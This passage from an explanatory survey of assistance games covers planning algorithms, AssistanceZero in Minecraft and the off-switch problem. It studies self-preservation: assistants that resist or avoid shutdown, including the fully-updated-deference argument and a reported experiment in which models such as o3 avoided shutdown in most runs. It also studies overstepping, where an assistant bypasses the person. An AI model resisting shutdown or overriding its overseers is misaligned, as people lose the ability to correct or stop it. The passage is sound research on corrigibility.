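instructions to choose from. In a kitchen with 20 recipes, that is more than four trillion. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the reduced problem might still be very challenging.

### Working out the person's choice instead of searching for it

Most of the coordinator's maps are pointless. For example, some tell a person who wants soup to ruin it. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid searching through these maps. Once the planner has fixed how the assistant will respond to everything the person might do, it can calculate the person's best action for each θ, so it only has to search over the assistant's plans.

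Write a plan as σ = (a_R, v), where a_R is the assistant's action now and v(a_H) is the plan it will follow if the person takes action a_H. Let α_σ(s) be the expected reward from following σ when the hidden state, which includes θ, is s. The value of an action to the person is

Q(s, a_H, σ) = Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) × α_v(a_H)(s′)

where the sum runs over possible next states s′. The value of the plan is then

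α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ × max over a_H of Q(s, a_H, σ)

The planner computes the assistant's policy with a modified Bellman update, which calculates the value of a current decision from the values of later ones. The planner starts at the end of the task and works backwards.

Consider the kitchen example again, with two rounds and γ = 0.9. As before, a sandwich takes two bread and one meat, and soup takes one bread, one meat and two tomatoes. Suppose the assistant's plan is to prepare meat first, then copy the person if they prepared bread or tomatoes, and otherwise do nothing.

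| Person's first action | Assistant's second action | Value if they want a sandwich | Value if they want soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | Bread | 0.9 | 0 |
| Tomatoes | Tomatoes | 0 | 0.9 |
| Meat | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The person chooses the action with the highest number in each value column, which is bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup. The original reduction would have required considering all 16 ways to assign one of the four actions to each of the two recipes.

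Malik and colleagues prove that the method still finds an optimal policy, and that it cuts the time and memory for each backward step by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|. With four actions and ten recipes, that factor is more than a million. In their tests with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds.

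The number of possible plans for the assistant still grows quickly with the number of actions. Even in the two-round kitchen, a plan consists of a first action and a response to each of the person's four actions, which makes 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 plans. With eight actions each, there would be 134 million. Both exact methods slowed down much more when Malik and colleagues added ingredients than when they added recipes. For larger kitchens, they combined their update with approximate planners, including one that computes values only for a sample of beliefs. With five ingredients and an hour to run, the standard version of that planner found a policy worth 0, while the version with their update reached the maximum of 0.9025, as it also did with seven ingredients. Lazarski and Fisac's one-round solution avoids this search in a special class of games, but they still consider planning over beliefs too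 slow to run while an assistant is working.

The update can also account for people who make mistakes. The planner averages Q over the person's actions, weighting each by how likely the person is to take it, instead of using the maximum. The Boltzmann-rational model provides these weights, but any model in which people choose according to Q works.

### The cooking test against inverse reinforcement learning

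Malik and colleagues compared the optimal pair of policies with standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which the person cooks as if alone. With three ingredients, the optimal pair always made the right meal, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time.

In an optimal solution for two recipes, the assistant starts with meat. A person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing would waste a turn if the person were cooking alone, but here the assistant infers from it that the person wants a sandwich, and makes bread. The plan in the table above, with bread as the signal for a sandwich, works equally well.

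Another simulation, with four recipes, varied the person and the assistant separately. The table gives the share of correct meals when the assistant expected the person to be perfectly rational.

| How the simulated person behaves | Assistant expects teaching | Assistant expects a person cooking as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, without mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches, with some mistakes | 96% | 97% |
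| Cooks as if alone, without mistakes | 74% | 70% |
| Cooks as if alone, with some mistakes | 36% | 38% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the person's behavior. An assistant that took the person's actions literally did as well with a teacher as one that expected teaching, which fits Milli and Dragan's results with real demonstrations. But when the literal assistant expected a noisy person, its success rate with teachers fell to about 75%.

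Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. The robot trained on the optimal solution was clearly more successful only with five recipes, not with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred that robot. Their ratings may have been influenced by knowing which robot was designed to be taught, although many reported behaving the same way with both. One said they chose ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible".

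### Why a standard algorithm learned not to help

Exact planning is infeasible in the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built, where the person's goal could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ structures. Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals. The game takes place on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each player has more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment.

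To train an assistant for a simulated person, Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that repeatedly runs a policy and raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. Without the plan, the trained assistant contributed 0% of the house, and the simulated person needed 203 building actions with it, compared with 200 when working alone.

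Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the failure to noisy rewards. The two players share a reward, so the assistant's score also depends on what the person does, and even a sensible guess about the house can be wrong. If a correct block earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, placing a block that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below one half. Early in training, p is nearly always below one half. The assistant therefore first learns that building loses points, and it stops building before it has learned to predict houses.

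Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and giving it extra training on which block belongs where, raised its share of the house to 7.2%. But this reward changes the objective, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could give the assistant a reason to stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. In those games, AlphaZero is given the rules for winning and the full state of the board. An assistant isn't given the reward of a move or the person's next action, so its network has to predict both. The network takes the history of the game as input and has four outputs, called heads.

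| Head | What it estimates | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which action the assistant should take | The actions that tree search favoured |
| Value | The total reward still to come | The reward that followed in practice games |
| Reward parameter | Which block belongs at each position | The true house, which the training program knows |
| Person's action | What the person will do next | What the simulated person did |

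The reward-parameter head gives a probability for each of ten block types, including air, at each of 1,100 positions. These 11,000 probabilities are enough to estimate the reward for placing a block, because that reward depends only on what belongs in that position. The head therefore doesn't need to store a probability for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goal structures.

To choose an action, the assistant simulates possible continuations of the game, building up a tree. Each simulation works as follows:

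1. From the current history h, pick the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average result of a so far, π is the policy head's probability for it, and N counts earlier simulations.
2. Draw the person's action at random from the probabilities that the network predicts.
3. Add both actions to the history and estimate the reward, averaging over the network's current belief about the house.
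4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a history it has not visited before, then use the value head to estimate the remaining reward.
5. Use the result to update Q for every action along the path.

The bonus in the first step directs the search towards promising actions it has rarely tried. During training, the assistant runs 100 simulations per move and then favours the actions it tried most often.

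The network receives the longer history at each step, so its belief about the house changes along every simulated branch. If the simulated person starts a second wall, the assistant's later moves on that branch can take the wall into account. The search can therefore value an action partly for what the assistant will know afterwards, which keeps learning and acting coupled.

In tests with a simulated person who imitated real players, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and used only the policy head, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during play. A version of the network without recurrent layers, which carry memory from one step to the next, did not help the person.

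### Choosing the simulated person

An assistant trained with an unrealistic model of a person may fail with real people, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared the eight human models described earlier. The models that plan use tree search to look for rewarding actions among those to which an imitation model assigns high probability. The table gives each model's cross entropy, a measure of prediction error, on the actions of people building alone.

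| Model of the person | Cross entropy | House completed alone after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 100% |
| Reward only, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates people building alone | 2.11 | 58% |
| Imitates people building with an assistant | 2.13 | 71% |
| Imitates both | 1.89 | 71% |
| Imitates people building alone, and plans | 2.18 | 82% |
| Imitates people building with an assistant, and plans | 2.25 | 92% |
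| Imitates both, and plans | 1.98 | 91% |
| Real players | – | 95% |

A cross entropy of 1.98 means that the model typically gave about 14% probability to the action the player took, while 12.23 means a probability of about five in a million. The PPO model approximates the Boltzmann-rational person of earlier sections, so this result counts against the assumption that most reward inference relies on. The imitation models built too slowly, apparently because small prediction errors accumulated.

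Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant on each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained on the models that combined imitation with planning did best overall, and those trained on the reward-only models did worst. The researchers chose the planning model that imitates both kinds of session.

This simulated person plans as if the assistant will do nothing. It therefore never chooses an action in order to teach the assistant, and can teach only by copying the recorded players' habits.

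### Results with simulated and real people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained much as companies train language models. The "pretrained" assistant learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games and acted when it was confident. The other started from this network and learned to imitate an expert human assistant, a step called supervised fine-tuning. All three worked with the chosen model of the person.

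| Assistant | Person's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant | House completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | 90.0% |
| Pretrained | 240 | 2.3% | 89.8% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% | 90.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 92.6% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated person 27% of their building actions. The imitation-trained assistant saved less than 2%, but it learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert assistance, whereas AssistanceZero trained for about eight million steps with a simulated person.

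Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then in four conditions in varying order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player. The participants could see a transparent blueprint of the house that their assistants could not see. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 and the human expert at 4.0, with 90% confidence intervals of ±0.3 to ±0.5 points. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

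The experiment does not include a full comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots to give responses people prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF normally compares single responses, but more than half of an assistant's actions in Minecraft are just movement, and it is hard to say whether a step left is better than a step up. They think assistance games could eventually be used to train chatbots too, but these results don't show whether that would work better than RLHF.

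### What an efficient algorithm can guarantee

AssistanceZero works well in tests, but there is no proof of how close its policy is to the best possible one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove such guarantees for a simpler game, which a person and an assistant repeat for T rounds. In each round the person sees their current preference θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Both have to learn, because they start with no agreement about what the person's actions mean.

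The paper measures success by assistance regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

The best pair is the one that would have earned the most reward over the same sequence of preferences, and α is the fraction of that reward the players are expected to match. The main result is two efficient algorithms, one for each player, with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair would have earned 900 over 1,000 rounds, the target is about 569.

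The difficulty is again the number of policies. With ten possible preferences, and four actions each for the person and the assistant, there are 4¹⁰ × 4⁴, or about 268 million, pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat the assistant's policy as a menu from which each of the person's actions orders one response. The person orders whatever best suits their current preference. Adding an item to a long menu never helps more than adding it to a shorter version of the same menu. This property, called submodularity, allows efficient algorithms to find a menu that is provably not too much worse than the best one.

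Suppose an assistant can bring any of three breakfast trays, but the person has only two buttons, and each button can be assigned only one tray. There are six equally common preferences. Tray A satisfies preferences 1, 2 and 3, tray B satisfies 4, 5 and 6, and tray C satisfies 1, 2, 4 and 5. A greedy method first assigns C to a button, because it satisfies the most preferences, and then assigns A or B to the other, which satisfies five preferences in total. Assigning A and B would have satisfied all six.

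The greedy method never does much worse than this. With k buttons, some tray from the best menu would close at least 1/k of the gap between the current menu and the best one. The greedy choice closes at least as much, so after k choices the remaining gap is at most a fraction (1 − 1/k)^k of the best total, and that fraction is less than 1/e. The algorithm in the paper uses a different method, which can handle changing preferences, but it reaches the same factor.

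No efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor better than 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof uses the fact that choosing trays for buttons is the maximum coverage problem, for which Uriel Feige showed that beating 1 − 1/e is NP-hard. A learner that beat this factor could be run on randomly drawn preferences until it found a choice of trays that also beat it. The limit applies to the worst case, and many games are easier. If the person has a button for every preference, for example, the buttons can identify each one perfectly.

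### How fast the two players learn

The person's algorithm uses past preferences to compute a good pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, and then follows the person's policy. The assistant does not know its policy in the pair and has to discover it from rewards. Whenever the person's algorithm switches to a new pair, the assistant has to start adapting again. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore design the person's algorithm to switch rarely. They design the assistant's algorithm to adapt quickly by learning separately what to do after each of the person's actions.

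Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret over T rounds then grows no faster than T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the person can use a short sequence of actions to tell the assistant which policy to adopt. With four actions each, for example, the assistant has 4⁴ = 256 policies, and a sequence of four actions can name any of them. Such a code improves the rate to T^(1/2), which is the best possible. Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and T^(1/2) is 100.

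These rates describe long-run growth and leave out factors that make the full bounds much larger. When each player has four actions, the T^(3/4) bound includes a factor of 16 and a logarithm. Even if its unspecified constant is 1, the bound gives no useful guarantee until the game has lasted more than 20 billion rounds. The algorithms may do far better in practice, but the theorem does not prove that they do.

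The sequence of preferences must also be fixed before play begins. With three preferences and two signals, a sequence that responded to the players' actions could force them to lose at least a sixth of a point per round compared with the best fixed pair, however long they practised.

The one-round model leaves out much of what makes assistance hard. Only what the players have learned carries over from one round to the next, so a task such as cooking a meal cannot continue across rounds. The assistant makes a single response to a single action, so it cannot boil the water, watch for a while and then ask a question. It can also learn from the reward after each round, which the assistant in the 2016 game cannot do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long tasks with one fixed preference, and assistants with private information, to future work. Their guarantee requires the person to follow the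 prescribed algorithm, which updates a plan for both players after every round, and real people are unlikely to do that.

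## When an uncertain assistant accepts correction or shutdown

Although an assistant that is certain of its reward function has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, as explained earlier, one that is still learning what the person wants may have a reason to allow it. Someone who tries to unplug the assistant probably knows something it does not. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this reason is strong enough for the assistant to allow the shutdown.

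### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is an assistance game built around a single action, which would be worth U to the person. The person knows U, while the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which earns U.
- It can switch itself off, which earns 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The person then either allows the action, which earns U, or switches the assistant off, which earns 0.

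A person who judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring therefore earns whichever is larger, U or 0. On average, the three options earn

act: E[U]  switch off: 0  defer: E[max(U, 0)]

Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, deferring is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better than both if the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative.

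Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting gives an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring gives an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 4 is the value of the information in the person's decision.

This works only because the person's decision depends on U. In the example, the person switches the assistant off 40% of the time. If a faulty fuse cut the power 40% of the time regardless of U, waiting to see whether it blew would earn only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is less than acting at once. The assistant would therefore have a reason to bypass the fuse, but it has no such reason to bypass the person.

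### Why deference shrinks as confidence grows

People sometimes press the wrong button. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whatever U is, deferring earns

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

This is more than the 2 from acting only while ε is below 0.4. The table repeats the calculation for a more confident assistant.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting earns | Deferring earns | Deferring is better if ε is below |
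|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10ε | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 − 10ε | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10ε | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10ε | 0 |

In this example, the assistant should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. If the person errs one time in ten, the assistant should defer when it is 80% sure it is right but not when it is 95% sure, so the person loses control even though their judgement has not got worse. A completely certain assistant gains nothing by deferring, and loses by deferring to anyone who might make a mistake.

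An assistant is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and a toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

The fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With the β of 1.4 from the coffee example, a person errs about one time in five when U is 1 or −1, but less than one time in a million when it is 10 or −10. The model seems optimistic about decisions that are both important and hard to understand.

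For a normally distributed belief about U, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain from deferring is

σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises. A correction is any decision that overrides the assistant's best guess, and the second term is the expected loss from corrections if they were made at random. With μ = 2, σ = 10 and a person who never errs, the gain is 3.91 − 0.84 = 3.07. If σ is 1 instead, the gain is less than 0.01, and an error rate of one in a hundred would eliminate it.

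*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for an assistant that estimates U from what the person tells it about their preferences. The assistant never bypasses a fully rational person, but it defers to an imperfect one only if it is uncertain about U.

A designer can't fix this by making the assistant as uncertain as possible, because the assistant also has to choose what to propose. Suppose a person wants one of two drinks, and the evidence identifies the right one 90% of the time. The right drink scores 10 points, and the wrong one scores 0 because the person refuses it. An assistant that uses the evidence and then defers to the person averages 9 points, while one programmed to ignore the evidence proposes a drink at random and averages 5. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the assistant was most useful when its uncertainty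 matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty did more harm when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

### What obedience costs

The off-switch game does not model where the assistant's belief comes from. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an assistant that learns θ from the person's orders. In each round the person orders an action, and the assistant decides whether to carry it out.

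Suppose a person orders coffee on three mornings and tea on the fourth. With the same prior and four-in-five assumption as before, the assistant is still 94% sure after the fourth order that they prefer coffee, so it makes coffee. This is a good decision if its assumptions are right. An assistant that always obeyed would make the preferred drink on 80% of mornings, while one that learned from the orders would eventually make it almost every time. But a person who wanted tea that morning would get coffee, because the model treats θ as fixed.

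Milli and colleagues prove that an assistant that learns a person's preferences with a correct model does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person never makes mistakes. In the long run, the learning assistant follows an order only when the order is optimal, so its advantage comes entirely from the orders it disobeys.

These results no longer hold if the assistant's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose an assistant knows about taste and price but not about sleep. When the person orders decaf in the evening, no value of θ explains the order, so the assistant treats it as a mistake. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, assistants whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less often than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Assistants whose models had extra, irrelevant features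 obeyed more often than necessary but did better than they would have by always obeying.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for features missing from an assistant's model. The assistant acts on the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the orders so far most probable. After one order, it should nearly always agree with that order, since it picks a θ for which the order is best. The assistant therefore obeys for a trial period and checks, for each order separately, whether it would have agreed. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. Milli and colleagues recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now, and aim eventually for assistants that decide when to obey.

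### When the reward model contains a mistake

The test can miss other errors. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a program that cannot tell two actions apart. For instance, if a person always chooses fresh milk over sour but the program records both as "milk", the program can predict every choice correctly and pass the test, but still pour sour milk.

Carey's main example is a sign error. An assistant can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and θ is equally likely to be either. In one assistant out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the assistant calculates that the risky action is worth 54 when θ is 1. It therefore takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ.

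In 5% of cases, the assistant has this fault and θ = 1. Those cases contribute 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the average. The other cases contribute at most 1.45, so the average is at most −1.05, and the person would be better off without the assistant.

Suppose the person can now order the assistant to shut down before the risky action does its damage. In the off-switch game, the assistant would infer from the order that the action was bad. Here, it can infer at most that θ is 1, which makes the faulty assistant value the action even more. It ignores the order, and the average stays negative.

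Shutdown works if the designers hard-code the assistant to obey that one order. The person can then ask for the safe action every time, and order a shutdown if the assistant starts the risky one. Working assistants earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty assistant will take any route it can find around the point where the person can stop it, which brings back the loss of 50.

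Carey also considers rewarding the assistant for shutting down. If the reward is large, even assistants that work correctly shut down, so they accomplish nothing. If it exactly equals what the assistant would have received by continuing, small differences in reward decide whether the assistant accepts shutdown. It lets the person stop it if avoiding the button would lose a little reward, but it avoids the button if it could gain a little by reusing the button's parts.

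Any design can fail if its programmers make a mistake, so the example does not show a flaw specific to assistance games. But Carey argues that a shutdown that relies on the assistant's inference needs the prior, the reward model and the list of actions all to be correct. Carey would prefer a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in an assistant that has no incentive to remove it.

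### More than one round, and questions that are not free

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) credit Freedman and Gleave with relaxing two more assumptions: that the game lasts one round and that consulting the person carries no penalty.

When asking the person has a downside, an assistant that is confident enough should act without asking, as in the tea and coffee example. People often want this, since an assistant that asked before opening every cupboard would be useless. Acting without asking also differs from resisting shutdown, because the assistant can still stop when someone tells it to.

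An assistant has a stronger reason to resist shutdown in a longer game. Suppose it expects to make drinks for 100 mornings. On the first, it offers tea and the person presses the off switch. In a one-round game, the assistant would gain nothing by staying on. With 99 mornings left, it could stay on and offer coffee the next day. If the person has an even chance of enjoying coffee, and enjoying it is worth 1 each morning, staying on is worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 on average.

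A third button, meaning "not that, but carry on", would solve this particular problem. If the person had that button and pressed the off switch instead, the assistant could infer that they did not want coffee either. This inference again relies on the person choosing the right button.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game is also limited because the assistant can learn about U only from the person's use of the switch. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection to basing shutdown on uncertainty.

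In its example, an assistant believes one of three reward functions is correct. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that the second or third must be correct. Suppose the assistant could earn 100 by pursuing the correct reward function and 0 by pursuing a wrong one, while the programmers would earn 60 without its help.

| What the assistant does | Expected reward |
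|---|---|
| Guesses between the two remaining reward functions | 50 |
| Divides its effort equally between them | 50 |
| Lets the programmers shut it down | 60 |
| Avoids shutdown, spends 5 on finding out which is right, then pursues it | 95 |

Without the last option, the assistant would accept shutdown, and more readily if it had more reward functions to guess between. The last option removes that reason to accept. The assistant can also resist before it has finished learning, because it can already foresee that it will be able to learn.

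Making the right reward function impossible to learn does not keep the assistant deferring to its programmers. As the Arbital article points out, the assistant defers because it thinks their behaviour reflects that function. If their behaviour does reflect it, the assistant can learn the function by watching them, and if it doesn't, the assistant has no reason to leave the decision to them.

If one of the three reward functions is the programmers' own, they are better off when the assistant resists, since 95 is more than 60. The danger is that all three could be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. It will ask for their favourite colour, but nothing they do will persuade it that they don't want paperclips.

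The same article reports an exchange in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky presses the objection to Stuart Russell. Russell replies that an assistant could become certain of something so wrong only if its prior gave the truth a probability of zero. If the prior excluded the truth but included something very close to it, people might still get 99.9% of the possible benefit, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. Russell adds that staying on to observe is itself an action that people might object to, for example if the assistant is blocking a railway line. The original argument for deferring therefore also applies to observing, unless the assistant is sure that observing is harmless.

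Yudkowsky answers that any learning rule people currently know how to write would end up far from human values, even after the assistant had collected all the evidence worth collecting. An assistant with a perfect rule would do the right thing, but it still would not let anyone shut it down. If the programmers had left out one line of the rule, they could not add it later. According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether an assistant can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

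Another reply is that a well-informed assistant need not always obey. A self-driving car should keep driving if its toddler passenger tries to switch it off, and Milli and colleagues show that an assistant with a correct model helps people more by sometimes disobeying. An assistant with a long future also has a strong reason to learn carefully before committing to a goal, since a short delay loses little compared with years of pursuing the wrong one.

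This is a good defence of an assistant whose model is right, but people mainly want an off switch in case the model is wrong. Carey's example shows that a single wrong sign can be enough to make the assistant ignore a shutdown command. Uncertainty about θ makes an assistant accept correction only for the kinds of error that its own model treats as possible.

### When each side knows something the other does not

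In the original game, the person knows everything the assistant knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and find that an assistant may bypass even a perfectly rational person.

In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code written for one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoff for not running the code is 0.

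| Person's computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person has to decide without knowing which code the assistant has. On version 1.0, running the code would earn −1 on average, so they refuse. On version 2.0, it would earn 2, so they agree, and the overall average is 1.

The two do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking, which earns 1 on average, and defers only when it has the newer code. The person knows this policy, so when the assistant defers, they know it has the newer code. They refuse the newer code on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, which earns 2.5 on average. The overall average rises to 1.75, so the person is better off even though the assistant bypasses them half the time.

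Giving the person more information might seem likely to restore deference. In a variant with three equally likely versions, it does the opposite.

| Person's computer | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant's best plan is always to defer. The person allows the code on version 2.0 and refuses it otherwise, for an average of 1. If the person can see the whole number, the assistant's best plan is to run code A without asking and defer only with code B. The person then refuses code B only on version 1.0, and the average rises to 4/3. Always deferring would now average only 7/6.

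With the extra digit, the person can refuse code B on version 1.0 and still allow it on version 1.1. But they can do this only if they know the assistant has code B, which they learn from its deferral. Garber and colleagues show that deference can also fall when the assistant has less information, or when it can send the person a few more messages.

If the assistant could simply tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision correctly, for an average of 5/3. Garber and colleagues prove in general that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed. For a powerful assistant that has seen far more than anyone could read, this may be impossible. (A later section covers assistants that gain by hiding information.)

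The best plan in these games is, by definition, the one that earns the person the most reward, so it isn't obvious that the person should mind when the assistant bypasses them. Garber and colleagues answer that a reward function may not capture everything the person cares about. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

### Ranking deference above the task

All these assistants defer only when they expect it to earn more reward. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead makes deference a goal in its own right and ranks it above the task. The assistant has five goals, in order of priority:

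1. Wait for the person's approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only what is true.
4. Avoid actions that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

The assistant still maximises a weighted sum, but the higher goals have such large weights that no gain on the task can outweigh them. In the first file-deletion game, task rewards differ by at most 10. Waiting scores +1 on the first goal and acting scores −1, so if the task has a weight of 1, any weight above 5 on the first goal is enough. The other goals need a somewhat larger weight.

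Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, the assistant always waits in a one-round game, regardless of what each side has observed or how often the person makes mistakes. This result removes the odd effects that Garber and colleagues found and keeps the assistant deferring even as it grows more confident.

When the assistant defers, the person gives up whatever it could have gained by acting alone. In the first file-deletion game, an assistant that always waits and cannot communicate earns 1 instead of 1.75. Nayebi's version allows messages, and if the assistant reported which code it had, the average would be 2. Messages don't help when the person judges badly. If an action is good with probability 0.95 and the person errs 30% of the time, deferring earns 6.5 and acting earns 9.

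An assistant that always defers can also do harm, because the person may approve something harmful. Nayebi proves that neither accepting correction nor benefiting the person implies the other. Benefit is guaranteed only if the person is vigilant, meaning that they always switch the assistant off when their evidence suggests its action would do more harm than good.

Nayebi's guarantees allow for small errors in learning the five goals, and the probability of failure grows in proportion to those errors. A sign error like the one in Carey's example would be large, and if it affected the first goal, the bound would guarantee nothing.

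The theorem for longer games is much weaker than the one for a single round. It requires certain gaps between the weights to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes all the weights, where γ is the discount factor. The smallest gap cannot be larger than the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of that total. The condition can therefore hold only if a reward in the next round counts for less than a ninth of the same reward now (γ < 1/9), whereas the cooking example used γ = 0.9.

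The philosopher David Thorstad calls the performance that such designs give up a "safety tax". His *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that whether this tax is justified depends on how likely AI systems are to resist shutdown when it matters, and that there is little evidence on this. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, 13 models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models that are now fairly old, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

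Thorstad also cites a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, who gave three leading models a clearer version of the strongest instruction to shut down. The models completely stopped resisting once the researchers explained how to comply. They also stopped when given a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them. Some of the original resistance may have come from models misunderstanding what the user wanted. The original experiment involved no serious harm, so it provides little evidence about what a model would do in a catastrophe.

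## When the assistant's model of the person is wrong

A sign error in the assistant's model of the person can do as much harm as the sign error in Carey's reward function, and the assistant will not discover it by watching the person for longer.

### Why behaviour alone does not fix preferences

Imagine someone who can have coffee or tea every morning and always takes coffee. At least three explanations fit.

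| How the person chooses | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | What the assistant should make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the drink with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Takes the drink with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Takes coffee whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use "planner" to mean the rule that turns a person's reward function into a policy. They prove that every possible reward function fits any observed policy when paired with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

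Noisy behaviour does not help the assistant tell whether a person is choosing what they value or acting against it. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of each choice depends only on β multiplied by the difference in value. A person with β = 1.4 who values coffee 1 point above tea picks coffee 80% of the time, and so does a person with β = −1.4 who values tea 1 point above coffee. Each observation is equally likely under both explanations, so the odds between them stay at their prior value.

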